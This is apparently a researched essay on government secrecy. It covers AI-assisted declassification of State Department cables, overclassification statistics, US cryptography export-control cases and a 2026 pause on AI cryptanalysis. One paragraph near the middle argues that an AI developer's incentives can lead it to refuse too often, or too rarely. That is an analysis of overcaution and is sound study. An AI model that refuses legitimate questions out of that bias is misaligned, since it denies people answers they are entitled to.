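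The model was less reliable when it withheld cables than when it released them. But it confidently withheld only about 1% of cables, so it made this kind of mistake on roughly one cable in a thousand overall. Among the cables it released, the error rate was also about one in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the wrongly released cables contain, since most 25-year-old diplomatic reports can do little harm but one might name an informant.

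In a second check, of 405 cables that the model had kept secret, agreement between the model and human reviewers fell to 58.1%. The department traced this to a misinterpretation of its declassification guidance, apparently by the reviewers, and fixed it by going over the policy with them again. If the same misreading had been common in 2020 and 2021, the model would have learned it, and agreement would have been high even though both were wrong.

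People still had to review about 20% of the 1998 cables. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables. The State Department planned to keep people checking samples, labelling new training data and watching for changes in subject matter. Cables from late 2001, for example, will discuss terrorism in ways those from 1995 seldom did.

A written rule is easier to change than a trained model. In July 2026, ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* announced new guidance telling reviewers across the government which historical information to refer to the State Department. A person can follow a new instruction after reading it once, but a model trained only on past decisions needs examples of new decisions, which people have to make first.

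Other agencies are now testing similar tools. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes briefings the board received that year. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had tagged the entries of its consolidated guide so staff could search them online. ARLIS, a university-affiliated laboratory, was testing AI models on real data to see which could help with declassification. The CIA demonstrated several of its own tools. The board published no accuracy figures for any of these tools.

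The government's newest rules on AI and classified information aim to prevent leaks. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) barred staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to any network not approved for such information. The notice doesn't cover whether an AI system may decide what is classified.

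## How much is kept secret needlessly, and what does it cost?

Overclassification means classifying information when the official standard does not require it, or at a higher level than the standard requires. In August 2025 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office told the President that overclassification was a longstanding, systemic problem. Some officials have guessed that as much as 90% of classified material doesn't need protection. Nobody has measured the share across the government, and inspectors who checked samples usually found a much smaller one.

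### What the guesses were about

According to The Washington Times (2004), Representative Christopher Shays told a House hearing in August 2004 that some people put overclassification at 10% and others at 90%. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, told the same hearing that it was about 50%. The opening statement at another House hearing in 2016 gave a range of 50% to 90% (U.S. Congress, 2017). That range left out the 10% estimate, although no study had ruled it out.

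The figures people often quote together on needless classification measure different things. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, said that only 10% of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets", which is a claim about motives. A Defense Department task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz reported in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information "could profitably be decreased" by perhaps 90%, which is a claim about costs and benefits. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees said that nine-tenths of classified information would no longer qualify under a new system they were proposing. The Information Security Oversight Office, which judged documents by the existing rules, estimated for over a decade that between 1% and 10% were unnecessarily classified.

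ISOO and the Seitz task force could both have been right, because the official standard leaves out the benefits of release. A document can therefore meet the standard even if its release would do more good than harm. The high figures also draw on insiders' experience, which is some evidence for them, but other insiders gave much lower figures.

Congress created a commission on secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which reported in 1997. Its *Rethinking Classification* compared several of these estimates and concluded that trying to quantify the problem precisely might be futile. Even the total amount of classified material was uncertain, because the government counted decisions to classify, and one decision could cover a single page or several hundred.

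The commission's own evidence was a set of examples, which show how needless secrecy happens but don't establish how common it is. An intelligence agency had classified a memo inviting employees' families to visit, because the person who signed it worked under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

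### What the samples found

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, to evaluate their agencies' classification at least twice. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors' joint council, covers 13 agencies. Four of them reported these results:

| Agency and review | Documents checked | Overclassified |
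|---|---|---|
| Defense, first review | 220 | 23 (10%), including some misclassified in other ways |
| State, first review | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| USAID (foreign aid), first review | 21 | 0 |
| Energy, second review | 232 | At most 17 (7%), because the count includes other major errors |

These samples are small. One of the State Department's 34 documents was found to be overclassified, but even if those documents were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 15%. Five inspectors general found overclassification in the first round and three did in the second. This doesn't show that agencies improved, because nine of the 13 didn't address the question the second time.

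The inspectors also had no accepted definition of overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that the Defense Department's review therefore dealt much more with how officials classified information than with what they classified and why. An employee who correctly copied an overcautious entry from a guide would pass such a check, so the inspectors' figures probably miss much of the secrecy that the Seitz task force complained about.

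In 2006, auditors examined a sample of records that agencies had removed from public access at the National Archives on national security grounds, checking whether they met the standard for classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) reports that 24% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12% were questionable. This is the strongest direct evidence of needless secrecy, but the records were historical and the public had already had access to them, so the rate for new documents could be very different. The Federation treated the audit as a snapshot of the whole government, which is a broader conclusion than the sample supports.

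Statistical work uses far more documents, but it measures how predictable officials' classification decisions were, not whether the secrecy was needed. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained software on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The software used the words of each cable and details such as its sender, recipient and subject to predict whether officials had classified it. It identified 90% of the classified cables, with fewer than 11% false positives.

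As with the State Department's later model, this shows that officials were fairly consistent, not that they were right. Among the cables the software wrongly expected to be classified, the researchers found hundreds that were marked confidential in the text but unclassified in the database. They also found unclassified cables that experts with security clearances thought had been highly sensitive, such as one reporting what an informant in Cyprus said about a kidnapping. So officials made mistakes in both directions.

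The researchers could not study every cable because the government was still withholding the text of more than 400,000. Secret messages were also over three times as likely as less sensitive ones to be missing their text in the database.

As of 2016, Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. An agency could run one by giving several officials the same 500 documents with the original markings removed. If they disagreed about 100 of them, the agency would know that at least a fifth of its markings depended on which official made them. Without such a test, nobody can say how many errors to expect from a careful official or from software that imitates officials.

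Documents can also stay classified after they no longer need to be. When the State Department's software first reviewed 121,536 classified cables from 1998, it identified 72,891 (60%) with high confidence as needing no further protection by the department, according to the American Historical Association. Most of these may have needed secrecy in 1998. But if a cable became harmless in 2003 and wasn't released until 2023, readers waited 20 years unnecessarily. An estimate of wrongly classified documents would miss that delay because the cable was rightly classified at first.

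### Why officials mark too much

In 1956 a Defense Department committee found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for letting sensitive information out, but he was "rarely criticized for over-protecting it". Goitein (2023), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, quotes this and similar findings from the next half-century in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*. She told the Senate that no one had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information.

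Under the current executive order, an official can lose pay or even a job for negligent overclassification, and the 2010 Act lets agencies pay cash awards for accurate marking. According to CIGIE, none of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had used either power. In *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, published in The Bulwark, a former intelligence officer admitted to disciplining people who mishandled documents, even by accident, but never anyone who overclassified them.

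Marking a document also takes less time than deciding it doesn't need a marking. The one overclassified document in the State Department's sample was a telegram whose author had copied the classification level from an earlier telegram, although the new one contained nothing secret. Similarly, a paragraph takes the level of its most sensitive fact, so someone who later quotes a harmless sentence from it may copy that level too.

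Removing a marking takes more effort, because someone with authority has to agree. When inspectors surveyed 1,988 derivative classifiers at the Defense Department, 83% knew that the department encouraged challenges to wrong markings, but only 135 people (about 7%) said they had made one, even informally. Some of the others may never have seen a marking they thought was wrong.

Officials can also gain from secrecy. Goitein describes a retired intelligence official who noticed that a classified report went to the top of a busy reader's pile and made its author seem more important. Secrecy can hide misconduct as well. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if releasing them might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

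### What it costs

The government and its contractors spent over $5.6 billion to protect classified information in 1995, not counting the CIA, according to the Moynihan Commission. The Federation of American Scientists gives the Information Security Oversight Office's figure for 2005 as $9.2 billion. The reported total for fiscal 2010 was $11.42 billion (Federation of American Scientists, 2011), and the estimate for fiscal 2017 was more than $18.39 billion (infoDOCKET, 2018). Consumer prices rose by only about 60% between 1995 and 2017, so most of the increase wasn't inflation, though changes in what agencies counted may explain some of it.

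These figures don't show how much needless secrecy costs. Most of the money goes to security clearances, guarded buildings and protected computers, and the direct cost of classifying documents is modest. A vault with 900 documents costs about as much to run as one with 1,000, so eliminating a tenth of the secrets would save much less than a tenth of the money.

Secrecy between agencies can endanger people as well as waste money. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification" and divide information too strictly among agencies. The CIA learned in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and in March it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not start looking for them until late August 2001. Both men took part in the attacks.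 Overclassification was only part of the problem. Officials also misunderstood the legal limits on sharing, and nobody was clearly in charge of the case, so a lower classification on one report might have changed nothing.

In science, needless secrecy usually causes delay. The Seitz task force warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion. One example is inertial-confinement fusion, which aims to release energy by compressing a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel. In one method, lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, and X-rays from its walls squeeze the pellet. Hydrogen bombs also use radiation to compress their fuel, so the US government kept much of this research secret until December 1993. By then, researchers in Germany and Japan had published experiments with this kind of laser-heated can. American scientists in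 the secret programme could read those papers but couldn't freely discuss their own results, and colleagues without clearances couldn't check their work.

It is hard to say how much the secrecy delayed the research. In December 2022, almost 29 years after the government lifted most of it, the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers had delivered. It used the X-ray method. The long wait suggests that building a big enough laser and making good enough pellets were greater obstacles than secrecy.

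### The case for caution

Officials sometimes have good reasons to withhold information that looks harmless. Facts can reveal more together than apart, as with the submarine-hunting drone's search pattern. Quist notes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that the Tolman committee wanted each reviewer to receive only the part he needed of its list of releasable and secret topics, because the whole list gave an overall picture of the bomb project. A fact can also look trivial out of context, as a travel booking in a 1970s cable does unless the reader knows that the traveller was on a secret mission.

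Another reason is that disclosure cannot be undone. Several American informants were executed after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed them to Moscow. Officials could in principle reverse a decision to withhold, but agencies seldom review a document in its first 25 years unless someone asks them to.

Defenders of secrecy can also say that critics choose their examples from released or leaked material. Goitein cites a Navy report on shark attacks, which stayed classified until 1958 although newspapers had covered some of the attacks. Nobody outside the government can point to a secret that is still protecting someone. The Moynihan Commission said that most recent wartime successes of secrecy were still classified. At the Environmental Protection Agency, inspectors thought that parts of a scientific report were overclassified, but they accepted the security office's explanation of the threat,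 which an outsider would not have heard.

This argument also applies to needless secrets, since outsiders can't point to the ones that are still classified. Some critics had also seen the secrets before their release. As the government's top advocate before the Supreme Court, Erwin Griswold had to defend its 1971 attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reviewed the items that agencies most wanted to protect and quickly concluded that most posed no serious threat to national security.

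### A reviewer who pays for only one mistake

Suppose releasing a report would do 50 units of good, but an adversary might use it to do 1,000 units of harm. An official who weighs both should withhold the report only if the chance of harm is above 5%, since 5% of 1,000 is 50.

Now suppose the official personally suffers a tenth of any harm, through blame and a damaged career, but only a thousandth of the lost benefit. For this official, the possible harm is worth 100 units and the lost benefit 0.05. Withholding is now the safer choice whenever the chance of harm is above 0.05%, a bar 100 times lower than it should be. In general, the official withholds when

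$$p > \frac{t}{s} \cdot \frac{b}{h},$$

where $p$, $b$ and $h$ are again the chance of harm, the benefit of release and the size of the harm, and $s$ and $t$ are the official's shares of the harm and of the lost benefit. If $t$ is zero, the official withholds anything that carries any risk at all.

If each of 1,000 reports would do 50 units of good and carries a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, releasing them all would do 50,000 units of good and an expected 10,000 of harm. The official withholds every one, for an expected net loss of 40,000 units. If checking a report properly takes an hour and stamping it secret takes a second, the official has a reason to stamp even a report that carries no risk.

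An official will choose well if they bear the same share of the harm from either mistake ($s = t$), even if they don't bear all of it. An agency could therefore correct the bias by checking random samples of each official's work and holding the official accountable for each error in proportion to the harm it does. But it would first have to agree on what counts as needless secrecy, and the inspectors general could not agree on that.

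An official who fears a permanent loss, such as an informant's death, should use a large $h$, which properly lowers the threshold for withholding. Outsiders can't distinguish this official from one who ignores the benefits of release, so the calculation doesn't show that every cautious official is self-interested.

An AI developer could have the same bias if it expects lawsuits, new regulation or terrible publicity when an answer helps an attacker, but loses almost nothing when it wrongly refuses a question. This is most likely when the people who would have benefited are not its customers, such as patients who might have received a better vaccine, or when every competing system refuses too. The bias should be weaker for everyday questions, because annoyed customers can cancel their subscriptions. It can even reverse if the victims are strangers and nobody can trace the harm to the system.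 The developer then bears little of the harm but still earns money from each useful answer, so it would refuse too rarely.

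## What happened when the United States tried to control knowledge of cryptography?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages private and to prove who sent them. A strong cipher protects a bank's customers and a foreign spy equally well. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' ciphers and helps secure American ones, so almost any published result can help one of these jobs and hurt the other.

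From the 1970s until 2000, the US government mostly tried to slow the spread of strong ciphers. In 2026 its main worry was that AI systems were finding ways to break ciphers already in use.

### The legal tools

The oldest tool is the secrecy order on a patent application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue one when the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". An inventor who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that agencies had delegated this power far down the ranks and that the Patent Office could not challenge their opinion. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

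The number of orders in force peaked at 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for 20 years. Because of a national emergency President Truman declared in 1950, agencies did not have to reconsider old orders until 1979. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. It had denied ten and settled eight.

In 1950, a Navy lawyer explained why a patent could reveal more than the product itself. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's barnacle-resistant paint and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". This was a sensible reason for secrecy, but agencies applied it unevenly. The Navy later patented another barnacle-resistant paint openly and licensed it to 24 users. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970,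 but the secrecy order on their patent application lasted until 1975.

An inventor could avoid all this by publishing the idea and giving up the patent, but export controls were harder to avoid. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as missiles, and exporting it required a licence. The Commerce Department then took over civilian encryption under its rules for dual-use goods.

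Both departments' rules cover technical information as well as objects. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A professor in Ohio who explains a controlled design to a visiting French engineer may need the same licence she would need to send the plans to Paris.

The main protection for scientists is the exemption for fundamental research, meaning research whose results they ordinarily publish and share widely. President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 says the government should restrict federally funded research of this kind only by classifying it. But the directive also allows restrictions in existing statutes, including the laws on exports and secret inventions.

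The exemption also depends on the intention to publish. A university can lose it by letting a sponsor veto publication. A scientist who withholds details at a review board's request can lose it too, which is one reason controlled access failed for the H5N1 papers. The Dutch court that first ruled on Fouchier's paper read a similar European exemption narrowly. The Commerce Department went further with encryption software in electronic form, refusing to apply its usual exemption for published material.

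### The first conflict

Before 1976, governments did most serious work on ciphers in secret. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that speakers at an upcoming conference might break the arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. At MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman delayed mailing their RSA paper to thousands of people who had asked for it.

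In May 1978 the Justice Department told the President's science adviser that requiring cryptographers to get a licence before publishing was, in its view, an unconstitutional prior restraint. The State Department kept the licensing scheme anyway.

That spring the NSA also tried secrecy orders. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device with a student. Another went to Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both groups complained to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

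The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a legal power to review papers before publication. Instead the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which brought together academics and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 it proposed a voluntary system:

1. The NSA would describe the topics that worried it and invite authors to send in manuscripts.
2. It would reply promptly and explain any change it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
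3. If the author disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise both sides. The NSA's director would choose two of them, and the President's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author could still publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that even voluntary review would discourage research that banks and other civilians needed for their security.

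Researchers sent papers to the NSA throughout the 1980s, and it objected to only a few. This suggests that the system was mild, but the number of objections doesn't reflect how many researchers chose another subject, toned down a paper before sending it, or ignored the invitation to submit.

Scientists could tolerate the system because it was voluntary, but this also limited what it could protect. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet, which made the request pointless.

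Secrecy orders continued alongside the voluntary system, sometimes against the NSA's wishes. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, issued one to Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The order required them to warn every American who knew of the work, though they had already presented it at conferences. The Patent Office soon withdrew the order, apparently at the NSA's urging. An Army reviewer had seen an application that mentioned cryptography, but the NSA knew the field and could tell that the work was already public.

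### Bernstein and his five items

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher called Snuffle. He submitted a paper on the method and two short programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. Snuffle was partly meant to show that the rules made little sense, because it turned a hash function, a kind of scrambling program that anyone could export freely, into a cipher, whose export was restricted.

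The department replied in August that Snuffle was a munition. In 1993 Bernstein tried again, dividing his material into five items so that officials could judge the paper separately from the programs. They told him that all five needed a licence. He appealed within the department, got no answer, and sued in February 1995. Four months later, three years after he first asked, the department told him that the paper, an explanation in English, had never needed a licence.

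The programs remained in dispute. Bernstein had written them in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, because someone could put it on a computer and encrypt messages within minutes. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use code to explain ideas precisely to each other. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional. By then the White House was moving the regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department. Patel ruled against the Commerce rules too in 1997, and the government appealed.

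On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to mathematicians' equations and held that the code's practical use did not cancel its value as expression. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people exported encryption code to encrypt things, so the rules mainly governed conduct.

The majority did not say that the government could never restrict encryption code. It objected to the way officials made the decision, and it relied on a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have passed it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure lacked three safeguards. The Commerce rules lacked them as well:

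| What *Freedman* required | What the encryption rules provided in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Officials may hold back speech only for a short, fixed period before a court decides. | Officials had 90 days, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had no firm deadline either. |
| A court must be able to decide promptly. | Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. |
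| The censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified. | The applicant had to ask for permission and then appeal to another official. |

The Supreme Court distrusted censors because "the censor's business is to censor", which makes them likely to be less receptive to free speech than a court. An official who is penalized only for wrongly releasing a paper has the same bias. A deadline and a duty to go to court partly correct it, because officials can then no longer suppress a paper by doing nothing.

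These safeguards can't guarantee a good decision because they don't specify how much harm justifies suppression. In 1979 the government itself took *The Progressive* to court and still won an injunction without addressing how likely the harm was.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The same month, the White House announced looser export rules, which took effect in January 2000. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

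The larger panel never decided the case. It went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules. As with *The Progressive*, the government changed course before a court set a lasting precedent.

### Why Karn lost and Junger won only in part

Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested whether the government treated printed code differently from software. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department told him he could export the book freely. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department told him the disk was a munition.

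Karn sued and lost in 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the arms export law barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list. He assumed that the code was speech but decided that the government was regulating it because it could encrypt, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over regulating encryption exports. The 2000 rule change removed most of what remained in dispute.

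The distinction between book and disk had some basis, since code on a disk doesn't have to be typed in. The makers of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in 12 books totalling over 6,000 pages and exported them legally. In 1997 about 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages. That much work might deter a single criminal, but it would have been trivial for any intelligence service.

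Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed a licence, but that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing similar code. The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that code is mainly functional. In April 2000 another federal appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, disagreed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

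The ruling in Junger's case was never withdrawn, unlike the Ninth Circuit's. But it settled less, because the court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding whether the old ones were lawful. The court also noted that national security could sometimes outweigh the interest in exchanging code. Karn and Junger show that the outcome depended heavily on the question a judge asked. The government won fairly easily when judges asked what the program could do, but struggled when they asked how officials had decided who could speak.

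### What the controls delayed, and what they cost

The controls did not keep foreigners from learning cryptography. By 1999 a survey at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls did make strong encryption less common in everyday software. From 1992 American companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using about 120 computers.

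Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A network that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years for 56-bit keys, and longer than the age of the universe for the 128-bit keys that Americans could legally use at home. Some companies shipped a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everybody else. Others sold the weak version everywhere because it was simpler to sell only one.

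Modern browsers and websites also still supported the weak export-grade keys 15 years after the government abandoned the rules, because programmers had never removed the option. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using these keys. One such attack, Logjam, initially worked against about 8% of the million most popular web domains. The restriction was meant to expose foreign messages, but it ended up endangering Americans as well.

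Estimates of the cost to trade varied widely. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council estimated lost sales of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The second figure includes indirect effects on online commerce that nobody could observe, so the first is a safer estimate of what exporters lost.

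The government argued that its eavesdroppers relied on foreign governments, criminals and terrorists using weak encryption or none. Many of these targets would never build a cipher themselves but would use whatever came with their software. Delaying strong encryption by a few years could therefore produce useful intelligence, even though everyone knew that strong encryption would arrive eventually. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the delay produced, because the successes are secret. But 13 of the research council committee's 16 members obtained clearances and heard classified evidence. They agreed with the other three that the secret details were not essential to the debate, and the committee recommended relaxing the controls.

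In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, invented essentially the same system as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, so the public benefited from it before then only because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman discovered it independently, less than four years after Cocks.

By 1974 researchers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers by comparing how they scramble similar messages. They strengthened the American standard cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. This is probably the best public example in the government's favour, since the United States kept its advantage for some 16 years while protecting its own standard. The secrecy harmed people who designed and used other ciphers in the meantime, because several of those ciphers turned out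 to be easy to break this way.

How long a secret lasts depends partly on how many people are looking for it. If each outside group has a 5% chance of finding it in a given year, the secret has a 95% chance of lasting the year with one group looking, and about a 36% chance with 20 independent groups. In the 1970s, few people outside governments studied how to attack ciphers. AI systems can now do some of that work for anyone with a good enough model.

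### The return of the dispute in 2026

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the government was running a licensing system in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, largely out of public view.

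An export control can easily affect Americans too. A company that is barred from serving foreigners has to check every customer's nationality or shut the service down for everyone. Bernstein had the same problem on a smaller scale, because he could not put Snuffle on the internet for Americans only.

The cryptography dispute began with findings that companies were still willing to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them warned designers without giving criminals anything to break into.

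The later findings were more dangerous. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days earlier, the federal bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said in a joint statement that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

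Both statements urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards. This redaction still revealed that weaknesses existed, which gave rivals more reason to look for them. The warning also hurt Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

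#### Who stopped work?

The companies' statement did not mention a pause, but several news reports did. They disagree about who paused, when, and at whose request:

- On 30 November The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know".
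- On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. As Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises it, the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.
- On 6 December VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.
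- The same day, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. In the version carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

Wheatley's summary of the Reuters story dates the NSA's order to the week of the public warning, which can't be right if Anthropic stopped in October because of the order. The other accounts may be compatible, since if a small team was allowed to continue, one source could call that a pause while another said the work had not stopped. In their statement, the companies say in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, which fits a partial pause but doesn't prove one.

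#### Is a pause worth it?

According to Geo News, the NSA was also considering restrictions on this kind of research. Under these restrictions, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

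A pause protects against theft better than secrecy does, because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did such research and who saw the results.

The disadvantage is that other people continue the research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do it anyway and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models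 only 90 days behind American ones.

The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. If a Chinese lab is 90 days behind and looks for the same weaknesses, it could find them in early March, well before a migration that ends in June. Most other organisations will probably take longer to migrate. The 90-day estimate is for general ability and may not apply to cryptography. The companies also have not revealed when they made their discoveries, so the lead may already be shorter. Even so, secrecy seems useful here mainly for gaining a few months to make repairs. A pause that also stops American researchers from checking the replacement ciphers could waste some of that time.

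One source told Reuters that the proposed clearances might leave some non-American cryptographers without access to their own work. The 1987 order similarly required three Israelis to keep quiet about theirs. The NSA is also responsible for both defense and spying, and Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that sees each new weakness first can have it repaired or use it for spying, and outsiders may not learn which it chose.

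As reported, the request has none of the three *Freedman* safeguards: a deadline, court review and a duty on the NSA to prove its case. Those safeguards apply to compulsion, and companies may agree to a request freely, but a company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model may not feel free to refuse. American courts have sometimes treated informal official pressure as censorship, but someone has to sue first. Bernstein could sue because he had a refusal letter from the State Department. A researcher whose employer has privately agreed to stop has no such letter and may never see the terms of the agreement.

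## Why do boards that review former intelligence officers' writing disagree?

For the rest of their lives, people who have worked for the CIA must show the agency anything they plan to publish about intelligence. Other agencies that handle secrets have similar rules. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says this system, called prepublication review, covers millions of current and former intelligence employees and military personnel.

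Reviewers can reach very different conclusions about the same manuscript. In 2020 two White House officials separately reviewed a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump. One concluded that the revised manuscript contained no secrets, but the other marked hundreds of passages as classified.

### What the CIA's board does

CIA officers sign a secrecy agreement when they join. According to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, their duty to submit work for review covers novels, speeches, résumés and even tattoos if they touch on intelligence, but not writing about gardening or wine. Authors need approval before they show a draft to an editor, a co-author or a relative, because someone could otherwise compare the draft with the published version and find what the board had removed.

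The procedure for former staff comes from the CIA's *AR 6-2 Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2010), an internal regulation:

1. The author sends in a draft, preferably a complete one.
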